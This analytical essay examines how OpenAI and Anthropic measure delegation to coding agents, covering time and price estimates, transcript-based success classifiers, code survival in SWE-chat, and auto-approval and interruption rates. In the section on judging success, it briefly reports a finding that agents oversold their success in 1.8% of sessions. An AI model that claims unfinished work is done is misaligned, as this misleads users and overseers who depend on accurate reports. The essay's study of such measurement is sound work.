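OpenAI scores a request by the estimated time a person would need to do it. Johnston and colleagues used gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to estimate this time for Codex requests and told it to count only hands-on work. If a change takes 20 minutes to write and the automated tests then run for three hours, the estimate should be 20 minutes.

In a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic used a classifier to estimate what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace, and calibrated the estimates against a public dataset of real job postings. A price depends on how long the work takes and on what people with the right skills charge, so it can reflect some difficulty that time alone does not. It also reflects factors unrelated to difficulty, such as a shortage of freelancers who know an old programming language.

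In the earlier study of its own staff, Anthropic used a complexity scale from 1 to 5, where 1 means basic edits and 5 means expert-level work that would take a human expert weeks or months.

These scores can rank the same two jobs differently. Copying 400 scanned invoices into a spreadsheet might take a person two days, but it needs little expertise and the hourly rate would be low. Finding a subtle security flaw might take only an hour, but it needs an expert, whose hourly rate would be high.

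The companies also scored different people in different months, and summarised the scores in different ways:

| Score | Whose work | Period | What the published figure describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated human time | Individual Codex users | December 2025 to May 2026 | Share of users with at least one request above a threshold |
| Freelance price | Claude Code users | October 2025 to April 2026 | Average session |
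| Complexity from 1 to 5 | Anthropic staff | February and August 2025 | Average transcript |

### Day-long requests on Codex

According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), the share of active individual users in the Codex sample who sent at least one request worth an hour or more of human work rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% in May 2026. The share who sent at least one worth eight hours or more rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. By May, 80.6% had sent one worth more than half an hour.

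"Individual" here means people on personal plans, free or paid. Johnston and colleagues randomly sampled 0.1% of those who let OpenAI train models on their data. Anyone working on an employer's confidential code has a good reason to refuse, so the sample probably leans towards personal projects and very small businesses.

The data for February and March are partial. If they cover fewer days, users had fewer chances to send a large request, and the shares for those months are too low. That doesn't affect a comparison of December with May, but December's share is also too low if people sent fewer requests over the holidays.

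The figures also describe the upper end of the range. If every request doubled in size, four-hour requests would become eight-hour requests. Four-hour requests are probably far more common than eight-hour ones, so the number of requests of at least eight hours could grow several times over. A 12-fold rise in the share of users above a high threshold therefore does not mean that the typical request grew by anywhere near as much.

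### One large request a month

A user counts towards these shares if they make at least one large request in a month. People who send more requests are therefore more likely to count, even if their typical request is no larger than before. If someone sends n requests in a month, each with probability p of being large, the chance that at least one is large is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose one request in 500 is an eight-hour job. Someone who sends ten requests a month then has a 2% chance of sending at least one such job, and someone who sends 150 has a 26% chance. These figures are close to the published shares for December and May. Matching those shares exactly requires the average number of eight-hour requests per user to grow about 14-fold, from roughly 0.02 a month to 0.3. Taken alone, the eight-hour series could be explained entirely by people sending about 14 times as many requests of the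 same kinds.

The one-hour series makes this less likely. If every user had sent 14 times as many requests, 99.8% of users would have sent at least one request worth at least an hour in May, but only 70.2% did. A 2.8-fold increase in requests would explain the rise from 35.4% to 70.2%, but it would have raised the eight-hour share to only 5.7%. So if all users behave alike, the fraction of requests worth at least eight hours, among those worth at least an hour, must have risen from about one in 20 to one in four.

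Users don't all behave alike, which weakens the argument. Suppose 30% of users never ask for anything that takes an hour, and the other 70% all ask for the same mix of tasks. If that mix stays the same but everyone sends 15 times as many requests, the one-hour share rises from 35.4% to its maximum of 70.0%, and the eight-hour share rises from 2.1% to 25.7%. Both results are almost exactly what Johnston and colleagues found, even though the mix of tasks hasn't changed.

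However, a 15-fold rise in five months is hard to believe. The daily agent time of the heaviest individual users was growing too slowly that spring to triple in five months. More frequent use probably explains part of the rise in day-long requests, and a shift towards larger requests probably explains much of the rest, but the published figures aren't enough to work out how much each contributed.

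Johnston and colleagues give shares of requests only for May 2026, sorted by position in a thread, which is Codex's name for a running conversation with one agent. They do not give the monthly share of all requests above each threshold. The first request in a thread was more than twice as likely as the fourth to need over an hour of human work. They suggest this is because users start with the broadest piece of work and then ask for narrower refinements.

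Even a monthly series of this kind could mislead, because the share of large requests can rise when people start new threads more often. Suppose 20% of opening requests are large and 10% of later ones are. In threads of four requests, 12.5% of all requests are large. If people start a new thread after every second request, the share rises to 15%, though nobody has become more ambitious. Johnston and colleagues could avoid this problem by tracking only opening requests.

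### Costlier sessions in Claude Code

In Anthropic's price series, the estimated value of the average Claude Code session rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026, much less than one might expect from the Codex figures. The series is an average over sessions, so it doesn't rise just because a user runs more of them.

Anthropic also sorted the sessions into nine kinds of work, based on the activity that best described each session's aim. Sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of the total. Operating software, which includes deploying and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21%. Writing and data analysis together rose from about 10% to 20%.

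Anthropic found large increases in estimated value within kinds of work, so a shift towards more expensive kinds can't explain the whole rise in the average price. Building sessions gained about 43%, operating sessions 34% and fixing sessions 32%. All three gains exceed the overall 27%, so either the other kinds gained less or the mix shifted towards cheaper work. The increases within kinds make the price series better evidence of growing requests than the Codex series, at least for interactive use. Anthropic left out automated sessions, where nobody exchanges messages with the agent, so it may have missed some of the largest jobs.

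The share of sessions spent fixing code may have fallen because Claude writes code that breaks less often, or because it finds and repairs its own mistakes while building, so the user doesn't need a separate session to fix them. Both would be improvements, though an engineer could also achieve the second by having the harness run the tests automatically. The share could also have fallen without any drop in the number of fixing sessions. If 33 of every 100 sessions are fixes and all other work slightly more than doubles, the same 33 fixes make up only 19% of the total. Claude Code's user base was growing fast in those months, so the number of fixing sessions may well have grown.

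The same development could explain why the average fix became more valuable. Suppose users bring Claude ten bugs, six easy ones worth $20 each and four hard ones worth $100 each, for an average of $52. If a new version of Claude Code catches three of the easy bugs before users see them, the remaining seven average about $66, which is 26% more. A better model may therefore have raised the average value without leading people to delegate harder work.

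Longer sessions could also raise the average price. Two $50 jobs in one session make a $100 session, so the average rises if people start continuing old sessions instead of opening new ones. The sample also contains only about 1.7 sessions per person, so it mostly compares people who used Claude Code in October with different people who used it in April. Similarly, when coding work moves from Claude.ai to Claude Code, as it did that winter, the remaining requests on Claude.ai can look simpler because the mix of requests has changed.

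A task's freelance price, which is what it would cost to hire someone, can also be far higher than the result's value to the user. In Anthropic's August 2025 survey, its engineers and researchers estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened without Claude. Their examples included exploratory experiments and "nice-to-have" tools such as interactive dashboards. A dashboard that a freelancer would build for $800 may be worth $50 to the person who asked for it. As agents make such projects cheaper, people will request more of them, and the average freelance price of delegated work can rise even if the new projects matter less than the old ones.

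### Harder work inside Anthropic

The average complexity of Anthropic's internal Claude Code transcripts rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on the five-point scale between February and August 2025. Anthropic's example of a task around 3.2 is fixing a Python import error, which occurs when a program can't find code it depends on. Its example of a task around 3.8 is building and tuning a caching system, which stores results so that a program doesn't have to compute them again. Designing one requires deciding what to keep and when to discard it.

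The second job is clearly harder, but the first job's rating seems surprisingly high. Programmers often fix an import error in minutes, yet it sits above the middle of a scale that ends at months of expert work. The classifier may have scored it too high, or it may have spread ordinary tasks across the whole scale rather than closely following Anthropic's definitions of the two ends.

The steps are probably unequal too, so the rating can show that work became harder but not by how much. Going from 1 to 2 might add half an hour of work, while going from 4 to 5 might add several weeks. A rise of 0.6 in the average rating could mean that 60% of transcripts moved up by one point or that 30% moved up by two, and the amount of extra work would depend on where on the scale they started.

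The kinds of work changed in the same direction. Implementing new features rose from 14.3% to 36.9% of transcripts, and code design or planning from 1.0% to 9.9%. Anthropic says Claude may have become better at these tasks, but adds that teams may have adopted Claude Code for different workflows. The data cover only relative shares, so they don't show whether the total amount of feature work grew.

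The planning figure may overstate how much design work engineers delegate. Many engineers told Anthropic in the same study that they kept high-level design for themselves, though they said the boundary kept changing. A transcript about planning may record an engineer thinking through her own design with Claude's help, which involves very little delegation. The shift to new features is stronger evidence of delegation, because someone who asks for a feature usually wants Claude to write it.

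### How well a model can judge difficulty

Language models produced all of these scores, so the scores are only as accurate as the models' judgement. The classifier changed between samples in the Claude.ai series, a source of error that OpenAI's Codex study and Anthropic's Claude Code study avoided. Johnston and colleagues name only gpt-5-mini as the judge of Codex requests, and Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for all the classifiers in its Claude Code study unless it noted otherwise.

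To check the time estimates, Johnston and colleagues ran their classifier on 1,000 random problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming website. The estimates had a correlation of 0.69 with the site's difficulty scores and 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers on each problem. At that strength, the estimates account for less than half of the variation in either measure.

Johnston and colleagues conclude that the classifier can tell simple tasks from complicated ones, which seems fair. But Codeforces problems are self-contained puzzles, written for contests that generally last a few hours. Real requests often depend on a large body of existing code, and someone who asks for a new payment system may leave many requirements unstated. The check also can't establish whether the classifier recognises eight hours of work, because the fastest solvers finish well within that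 time. The classifier's estimates tended to be longer than these solvers' times. Johnston and colleagues attribute this partly to the speed of competitive programmers, which is plausible, but the true size of an "eight-hour" request remains uncertain. OpenAI advises readers to treat the thresholds as "directional rather than exact".

Random errors distort the Codex series more than they would an average, where overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out. A single overestimated request can put a user above the eight-hour line, and underestimates of her other requests don't bring her back below it. If the classifier wrongly gives eight hours to one request in 1,000, it will wrongly count about 2% of people who send 20 requests a month and about 6% of those who send 60. The error rate can't have been much higher than this in December, when only 2.1% of users were above the line. Such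 errors could therefore account for most of the December figure but only a small part of the May figure, unless the classifier became much less accurate as requests changed.

Anthropic compared its labels for Claude Code sessions with data that the software records automatically. More than 90% of the sessions that the classifier labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. This supports the labels for type of work, but it doesn't test estimates of value, since a session that changes code can be worth $10 or $10,000. Anthropic also reports that its classifiers agree with a strong reference model on most sessions. This is weaker evidence than agreement with people who know the work, because both models may overrate the same sessions. Anthropic doubts that human labels would settle the matter, because the sessions may be too long and complex for people to judge reliably.

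It also describes the match between a session and a job posting as "fuzzy", and recommends using the prices only for comparisons. Even comparisons over time are reliable only if the error stays constant, and it could change.

People may have started to write longer prompts. A long prompt often describes a bigger job because it lists more features, and it should then get a higher score. But it may also contain a pasted error log, company background or style rules, which add little to the work. If the classifier treats length as a sign of a bigger job, its scores will rise as users learn to explain their requests more fully, even if the jobs stay the same size.

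The product can also add text. Codex users can invoke skills, which are reusable written instructions for particular kinds of task, and the share of weekly users who did so rose from 5.4% on 1 March 2026 to 26.6% on 11 June. OpenAI's prompt tells the classifier, gpt-5-mini, to ignore system messages, tool instructions and copied helper text, apparently to prevent this problem, but the model may not manage to ignore them. OpenAI also says the classifier has access to Codex transcripts. If it reads the agent's replies as well as the user's request, an agent that does more work, or just writes more, could make the same request look larger.

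Longer prompts don't necessarily inflate the scores. A detailed prompt that names the faulty file and explains the repair leaves less for a person to work out, so a good classifier should estimate a shorter time for it than for the two words "fix it". The Codeforces check doesn't compare long and short versions of the same problem, so it can't show whether length alone changes the estimates. OpenAI could test this directly with little effort by rewriting a few hundred requests in short and long versions that ask for the same work and checking whether the estimates change.

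### What people hoped for

A very short prompt can also get a high score. An experienced developer might need 60 hours to fulfil the request "build me an online shop with payments and stock control", so it belongs far above the eight-hour threshold, whether or not Codex delivers a working shop.

The estimate describes what the user asked for, and a user can ask for more by adding a few words. The price of a Claude Code session has a similar weakness. Anthropic judges success with separate classifiers and can't see whether anyone used the code afterwards. The difference between what people ask for and what they get is probably largest for the largest jobs, since Anthropic has found that Claude's success rate falls as the estimated time a human would need rises. Requests for the largest jobs also grew fastest on Codex.

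Repeat use would be better evidence of usable results, but the Codex series doesn't show whether the same people kept delegating day-long jobs. A user is counted after one attempt in a month, and different people may be counted each month. The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026. If a quarter of each month's new users tried one day-long job, were disappointed and never tried another, their attempts alone could keep the share high as long as enough new users kept arriving.

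## Whether the delegated tasks succeed

Harder requests are evidence of capability only if the work still gets done. If the model, the product and the users had all stayed the same while requests got harder, success should have become rarer. The opposite seems to have happened in Claude Code, where both the average value of a session and the success rate rose between October 2025 and April 2026, so the model, the product or the users probably improved. However, "success" here mostly means that a language model rated the work as successful based on the transcript, often after a person had corrected the work along the way.

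### Judging success from a transcript

In its study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic measures success in two ways. For "judged success", a classifier reads the whole transcript and labels the session as succeeded, partially succeeded, failed, or no clear goal. Anthropic excludes the sessions with no clear goal (about 7.7%). For "verified success", a session must count as a judged success and also contain at least one hard sign that the work was done. Another classifier looks for these signs, which include passing tests, the user's explicit confirmation, and commits (changes saved to a project's history) that match the work.

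In sessions that changed code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and at least partial success 89% of the time. Many of the sessions that reached at least partial success but weren't verified may have only partly worked. Others may have fully succeeded without leaving clear evidence, for example because the user copied a working script and closed the window.

Verified success is the stricter measure, but it can rise even when actual success does not. Suppose 60% of sessions succeed and half of those contain a passing test or a commit, so the verified rate is 30%. If a new version of Claude Code runs tests more often, and two-thirds of the successful sessions now contain one or the other, the verified rate rises to 40% even though no more tasks succeed. Users' habits can also affect the rate. Managers had the highest verified rate of the ten largest occupational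 groups, and Anthropic suggests they may simply be more likely to confirm that they got what they asked for.

Even careful readers disagree about how successful a session was. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from open-source developers who had chosen to publish their logs. Two members of the team independently scored the success of 90 sessions from 0 to 100. They ranked the sessions in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.76, but only about half of the variation in their scores came from differences between the sessions, and the rest came from the raters. Anthropic's four labels should be easier to agree on than a 100-point scale, but the result still suggests that comparisons between sessions are more reliable than any absolute success rate.

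A classifier might also label a task successful because the agent wrongly claimed to have finished it. Such claims may be fairly rare. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research group Transluce, which found that agents oversold their success in 1.8% of the sessions in the dataset.

### Rising success on harder work

The largest reported improvement comes from Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic found that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Claude classified the sessions by complexity, using four levels, and by whether they succeeded. The doubling is within the top level, so a shift towards easier levels can't explain it, though the tasks within that level may have changed.

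Anthropic's main text doesn't give the success rates before and after the doubling. If the rate rose from 10% to 20%, Claude still failed at four out of five of the hardest tasks, but if it rose from 40% to 80%, Claude went from usually failing to usually succeeding.

The intervention figure covers all sessions, including the easy ones. It would also fall if people started new sessions more often, because an engineer who splits one long session into two will have half as many interventions per session, even if she steps in just as often. The figure must measure something different from Anthropic's earlier count of human turns, because that count had fallen to 4.1 per transcript by August, while the later study starts from 5.4 interventions per session in the same month.

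Even so, the two changes are more informative together than either is alone. If staff had raised the success rate by supervising Claude more closely, interventions should have increased, and if they had reduced interventions by checking less, success on hard tasks should have suffered. A better model would explain both changes, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 during this period. A better harness would also explain both, as would engineers having learned to give clearer instructions at the start.

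Anthropic reports that the success rate of code-changing sessions in Claude Code rose over the seven months from October 2025, both for people in software occupations and for everyone else. It doesn't give the size of the increase in the main text. The gap between the groups stayed at about five percentage points, with verified success averaging 34% for software occupations and 29% for the others. The parallel rise is consistent with a shared cause, such as a better model or product, though both groups could also have learned at the same pace.

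Looking only at sessions that changed code reduces the effect of changes in the mix of work on the verified success rate. Writing and data analysis made up a growing share of Claude Code sessions, and a finished report rarely comes with a passing test, so the verified rate across all sessions could have fallen even if Claude was getting better at every kind of work.

Since the work was also becoming more valuable, even a small rise in success suggests that something improved. But without knowing the size of the rise, it is impossible to tell whether the improvement was large. A rise of one or two points could come from Claude committing its work slightly more often.

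### A time horizon from real use

In its January 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic built a counterpart to METR's time horizon from a week of real use in November 2025. For each conversation or API record, Claude estimated how long the task would take a person and judged whether it had succeeded. Anthropic then calculated the average time and success rate for each entry in the government's list of occupational tasks, kept the entries with at least 100 observations, and fitted a straight line through the averages.

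In the API data, the success rate fell from around 60% for tasks of less than an hour to roughly 45% for tasks of five hours or more, and the trend line crossed 50% at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, the rate fell much more slowly, and the trend line reached 50% at about 19 hours only when Anthropic extended it beyond the data.

| | Claude.ai | API | METR's test of Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tasks | Users | Business customers and developers | METR |
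| What counts as an attempt | A whole conversation | One request and one response | A whole task |
| Human help during the attempt | Often | None | None |
| Source of the human time | Claude's estimate | Claude's estimate | Mostly people timed on the task |
| Length at which success is 50% | About 19 hours, extrapolated | 3.5 hours | About 2 hours |

The 19-hour figure is very sensitive to the slope of the line. The average Claude.ai conversation involved a task that would take a person 3.1 hours, and 67% of conversations succeeded. A line from that point to 50% at 19 hours falls by only about one percentage point per hour. A slope of 1.4 points per hour would move the 50% mark to about 15 hours, and a slope of 0.8 points would move it to about 24.

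The 3.5-hour figure is within the range of the data, but it isn't much more reliable. The API line falls by roughly three points per hour, so a classifier five points stricter at every task length would move the crossing to under two hours.

Weighting also makes a difference. Across all API records, the average task was 1.7 human hours long and the success rate was 49%. A least-squares line passes through the average of the points it is fitted to, so if every record had counted equally, the line would have passed close to 49% at 1.7 hours and crossed 50% at a shorter length. Anthropic's line crosses 50% at twice the average length, probably because it weights every kind of task equally, however often people request it. If so, API calls succeed less often in the kinds of work that people request most.

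Averaging by kind of task can also hide long jobs and how often they fail. Suppose nine out of ten jobs of a certain kind take an hour and succeed 70% of the time, while the tenth takes 21 hours and succeeds 10% of the time. On Anthropic's chart, these jobs would appear as a three-hour task with a 64% success rate, although none of them takes three hours.

Length seems to explain only a small part of the failures in the API data. METR's curve approaches 100% for very short tasks, but on the API even tasks of less than an hour succeeded only about 60% of the time. One reason may be that each record contains a single request and response, sometimes from the middle of a longer job, so the classifier can't detect whether the next step fixed the problem. But Naam's analysis of real work at Google and OpenAI also suggests that short tasks fail more often in practice than in tests.

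The human times are uncertain too. When METR used a language model to estimate such times from its staff's transcripts, it had only 34 labelled tasks to check the estimates against. It also warned that such estimates are probably too long for people doing work they specialise in. If Claude's estimates have the same bias, both of Anthropic's horizons are too long.

### Choosing tasks and rescuing them

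Anthropic says its measure differs fundamentally from METR's because of selection. METR gives every model the same tasks, while users bring Claude the tasks they think will work. Suppose a company has 100 three-hour jobs and Claude could do 50 of them. Employees hand over the 40 most promising, and 32 succeed. The recorded success rate on three-hour jobs is 80%, although Claude's true rate is 50%. The records also omit the other 18 jobs that Claude could have done.

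Selection also makes progress hard to see. If people delegate a job whenever they think it has about a two-in-three chance of working, then as models improve, the jobs will get harder and the success rate will stay near two-thirds. Anthropic similarly warns that better models might not improve its chart, because users may bring harder versions of the same kinds of task. The chart would show those harder versions as progress only if Claude gave them longer time estimates. A flat success rate is therefore compatible with rapid improvement, but showing that improvement requires separate evidence that the work got harder.

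Users also help with the tasks they have chosen. Anthropic suggests this help is why success falls so slowly on Claude.ai, where people can break a large job into steps and correct Claude after each one. Suppose a job has five steps and Claude gets each one right 80% of the time. Working alone, it completes the whole job 33% of the time. Now suppose a user notices every failed step and asks Claude to try once more, and the second attempt is as likely to work as the first. Each step then succeeds 96% of the time and the whole job 82% of the time, even though the model is no more capable than before.

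Part of the difference in success rates between Claude.ai and the API must come from the mix of tasks. Computing and mathematical tasks made up 52% of the API sample and 36% of the Claude.ai sample, and they seem to be harder to complete. On Claude.ai, the success rate was 61% for software development and 78% for help with everyday life. But 61% is well above the API's overall rate of 49%, so the API's larger share of coding can't explain the whole difference.

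However, conversation does not always help. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) gives agents existing coding tasks through a simulated user, who starts with incomplete instructions, gradually reveals the other requirements, inspects the work and asks for revisions. The original tests still determine success. The strongest models solved only about half as many tasks in this form as in the original, even though they had longer interactions and used many more tokens.

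This doesn't contradict Anthropic's explanation. The comparison in *SWE-INTERACT* is with an agent given complete instructions at the start, which few real users provide. Users make success more likely when they catch mistakes and less likely when they mention an important requirement only after an hour, and many do both. METR's tests leave out both effects, so a model's measured horizon could be longer or shorter than it would be with a typical user.

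### What developers keep

The developers in SWE-chat use a logging tool from Entire.io, which links each session to the code that they eventually commit. This lets Baumann and colleagues measure how much of the agent's work people keep, which Anthropic can't do. In the data up to September 2026, 59.4% of the code that agents produced ended up in a commit. Developers deleted or chose not to commit about 30% of the total, and the agents themselves rewrote much of the remainder.

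Discarded code may still have been useful. For example, an agent may write a temporary script to find a bug, which the developer deletes once the bug is gone. Developers could also be keeping the agent's ideas but rewriting the code themselves, though this seems uncommon. When Baumann and colleagues checked 100 deletions by hand, 92 of the deleted pieces did not reappear in the commit in any form.

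The survival rate rose from 44.3% in the dataset's first release, in April 2026, to 59.4%, but this may not mean that agents improved, because the sample also changed. The number of code repositories grew from 205 to 707, and Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% to 69%. A single repository can also have a large effect on the results, and Entire.io's own repository still supplied about 16% of the sessions in September. Comparing the same developers in both periods would provide much better evidence.

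Developers may also keep more of an agent's code because they check it less. In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, 65.0% of its output survived, compared with 55.9% in sessions where person and agent both contributed. Baumann and colleagues note that this could reflect better output or less scrutiny. There is some reason to suspect less scrutiny, because an automated security scanner flagged 0.47 new problems per 1,000 lines in commits written almost entirely by agents, 0.15 in shared commits and 0.12 in commits written by people. A third of all the problems came from a single rule about automated build settings, so the figures don't show that agents' code is several times more dangerous. Still, the flagged code had been committed, so a commit, one of Anthropic's hard signs of success, doesn't guarantee good work.

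Baumann and colleagues also found that sessions in which agents wrote almost all the code cost more per committed line, with a median of $2.71 per 100 lines against $0.92 for shared sessions. Much of this gap could come from the calculation, which divides the agent's cost by all committed lines, including those the developer wrote. A shared session therefore looks cheaper when the developer writes more of the code.

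The dataset may be missing the worst sessions, because a session's log never reaches it if the developer gives up on the agent's work and commits nothing. Baumann and colleagues used a language model to judge the sessions they had, and the average score for success was 73.2 out of 100. They calculate that if 20% of all sessions were abandoned and missing from the data, and each deserved a zero, the true average would be 58.6. Anthropic's Claude Code study doesn't have this gap, because the company's records don't depend on anyone committing the result.

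### Whether corrections became rarer

In the Claude Code sessions in SWE-chat, users interrupted the agent or pushed back on about half of their prompts. They interrupted in around 4.5% of turns, and far more often waited for the agent to finish before telling it something was wrong. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, so users had to find most problems themselves.

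These rates stayed roughly stable from January to September 2026, while several better models came out. This can be consistent with the falling number of interventions among Anthropic's staff, because the SWE-chat figure is a rate per prompt and Anthropic counts interventions per session. If a better agent needs fewer prompts to finish a job, the number of corrections per session can fall while the share of prompts that contain one stays the same. For example, if a job that took four prompts and two corrections now takes two prompts and one correction, the number of corrections has halved but the rate is still 50%.

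Developers also left more of the work to agents. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the committed code rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. If developers were delegating harder tasks as the agents improved, the rate of pushback could stay flat for the same reason success rates can.

Pushback is an imprecise measure of failure. Baumann and colleagues count a prompt such as "actually, let's do X instead" as a correction, even if the agent did exactly what the user first asked for. Similarly, Anthropic found that Claude Code users most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Another 7% of interruptions happened because users had enough help to continue alone, and 5% because they had changed their requirements. The classifier in SWE-chat also makes errors, and agreed with human labels on whether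 a prompt was pushback only 79% of the time.

It is easier to see how corrections relate to capability when every agent gets the same tasks. *SWE-Together* (2026) turns real sessions from SWE-chat into repeatable tasks, with a simulated user who pursues the original user's goals and corrects the agent when it goes wrong. Agents that performed better needed far fewer corrections. This supports treating a fall in intervention as evidence of capability, provided the work hasn't also become easier. However, the simulated user can't interrupt an agent during a turn or edit files directly. The method also works best when the goal is clear from the start, so it covers less of the vague, exploratory work in which people may have to correct agents most.

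## How users learn to delegate

Experienced Claude Code users more often let the agent act without asking than new users do, and long-standing Claude users succeed slightly more often. People may therefore be learning to delegate, which would increase delegation even if the models never improved. But experienced users may have been different from the start. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed about 12,000 chatbot users and found that individuals changed very little.

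### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, such as running a command. Users can turn off these requests, a setting Anthropic calls full auto-approve. In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve roughly 20% of the time. The share rose gradually with experience and passed 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic thinks this reflects growing trust, though it adds that some people may just be changing a default setting to suit them.

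Experienced users also interrupted Claude more, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Interrupting can replace approving each step as a form of supervision. Users who approve every step can refuse a bad command before it runs, so they rarely have to interrupt. Once they stop approving steps, interrupting is the main way left to stop a mistake.

The switch to auto-approval probably doesn't explain the whole increase in interruptions. If it did, and all sessions had the same number of turns, users would have to interrupt about 1% of turns when they approve actions by hand and 21% when they don't. Longer turns may explain some of the rest, because they give users more chances to interrupt. A user who steps in after one action in 100 interrupts about 5% of turns with five actions and about 9% of turns with nine, even if she is equally watchful in both. Anthropic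 also suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks and may know better when to step in.

The figures may exaggerate how much individuals changed. They cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Most people who use Claude Code that heavily are probably professional programmers, who may have preferred auto-approval from their first week. The 20% figure, by contrast, covers everyone who tried the product, including people who soon gave it up.

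### Small gains in success

Practice could also make people more skilled. In the March 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier had conversations that were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, in Claude's judgement, than everyone else's. Part of that gap came from what they asked for, since it was about 3 points within the same narrow kind of task, such as corporate financial analysis. It was about 4 points when Anthropic also adjusted for the model, the country and the purpose of the conversation.

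These adjustments control for differences between tasks but not between people. An accountant who joined last summer may write better instructions for a financial analysis than a student who joined last week, but the accountant may have written equally good ones on her first day.

Even if practice explains all of long-standing users' 4-point advantage, it can't change the average success rate much. If their share of conversations rose from 40% to 60%, the overall rate would rise by only 0.8 points. The average user of a fast-growing product may not even be getting more experienced. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026, so at least half of them had been using it for about six weeks or less. Learning therefore explains what the heaviest users do, such as leaving an agent alone for 45 minutes, better than it does changes in the average.

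### Knowledge of the subject

People also get more out of an agent when they know the subject. In Claude Code, experts' prompts lead to more actions than novices' do, but the adjusted difference is only 9% per expertise level.

The difference in success is larger. Anthropic compared sessions from the same month that involved the same kind of work, on the same subject and of similar value. Novices reached verified success in 15% of their sessions, while users rated intermediate or higher reached it in 28–33%. Novices also gave up more easily. Of the sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of novices' failed without producing any code, compared with 5–7% of everyone else's.

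A classifier rates users' expertise from the transcript, based on how precisely they give directions, what they ask Claude to verify, and whether they correct Claude more often than Claude corrects them. Another classifier rates success from the same transcript, so the two ratings may not be independent. The same request may make a user look like an expert if Claude gets it right at once, or like a novice if it leads to an hour of confusion.

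Expertise here means knowledge of the task, not experience with AI. A senior engineer asking her first question about the Rust programming language counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if she knows exactly which rules her script must enforce.

Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied tens of thousands of users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and found that developers with more years of work experience accepted the agent's edits more often. *The productivity impact of coding agents* (Schulz, 2025), a summary published by Cursor, reports an increase of about 6%, relative to the average, for each standard deviation of experience. Schulz suggests that these developers may be more skilled with agents, more confident in judging code, or working on better-defined tasks.

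People take years to become experts in a subject, so growing expertise can't explain much of a seven-month trend unless experts account for a rising share of the work. Tracking the benefit of expertise could still help test capability. Anthropic suggests that if this benefit shrinks over time, models may be starting to supply the judgement that users now bring. Practice is a less likely cause, because novices who learned the subject would be rated as more expert.

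### Why long-standing chat users hand over less

On Claude.ai, however, Anthropic found that long-standing users were much less likely than newer ones to hand over complete tasks, and more likely to work through several versions with Claude. The year before, it had suggested that automated use might be more typical of experienced users, but it now says the evidence suggests the opposite.

Part of the difference may come from what people ask for. Newer users more often want a haiku, a sports score or suggestions for party food, and one message is usually enough for those. Long-standing users more often want help revising a manuscript or raising money for a start-up. Anthropic adjusted for such differences when it compared success, but its comparison of directive use is an unadjusted difference in averages.

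Skilled users may also have found that handing over a whole task at once works badly. *Agentic Much?* (2026) cites observations of 19 developers using Cursor, in which those who delegated a whole task succeeded less often than those who split it up. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) draws on 13 field observations and a survey of 99 developers, all with at least three years' professional experience. These developers planned the work, supervised the agents closely and didn't use them for complex tasks. Both findings concern 2025 agents, so some of these habits may have been sensible responses to weaknesses that newer models no longer have.

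Experienced users can delegate less on Claude.ai and still auto-approve more in Claude Code, because a programmer who lets Claude run every command without asking may still send it many prompts. Code is also easier to check than most writing. A programmer can leave an agent alone and run the tests afterwards, but someone who needs a persuasive memo has to read each draft and explain what is wrong with it. Anthropic expects trust to grow more slowly in fields such as law and medicine, where checking the work may take a lot of effort. The product also matters. In its June report, Anthropic attributed about two-thirds of the autonomy gap between Claude Code and its chat and office products to people delegating the same tasks more fully in Claude Code.

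### Practice, sign-up date and calendar date

How much a person delegates could depend on how long she has practised, what kind of people were joining when she signed up, and which models and products are available now. But her tenure is today's date minus her sign-up date, so knowing any two of these gives the third. No amount of data can therefore separate steady trends in all three without an added assumption. Statisticians call this the age-period-cohort problem.

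Suppose users delegate 20% of their work to AI when they join and one percentage point more each month after that, regardless of when they joined. Practice alone could explain this if each month of it adds a point. The data would look exactly the same if practice had no effect but better models added a point a month for everyone, and each month's newcomers were cautious enough to delegate a point less than the previous month's would with the same models. Both explanations give the same share because a user's tenure is the current date minus the sign-up date.

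Anthropic compared the success rates of newer and longer-term users during a single week in February 2026. Everyone was choosing from the same models that week, so a change in models can't explain the gap. But users with six months' tenure had all joined in August, so the gap could come from their practice or from the kind of people who were joining then.

The auto-approval figures mix all three influences. Users had their first sessions throughout the five months, but nobody could reach a 750th session until late in the period, after Claude Opus 4.5 had come out. Better models may therefore explain some of the apparent effect of experience.

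People who give up also disappear from the data. Suppose 100 people join. Half succeed 75% of the time and half succeed 55% of the time, so the average is 65%. Six months later, 45 of the first group and 15 of the second are still using the product. Their average is 70%, although nobody has improved. This five-point difference is the same size as the gap Anthropic found before adjustments. Anthropic acknowledges that its data has this survivorship problem because it leaves out people who signed up a year earlier and then stopped.

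### Following the same people

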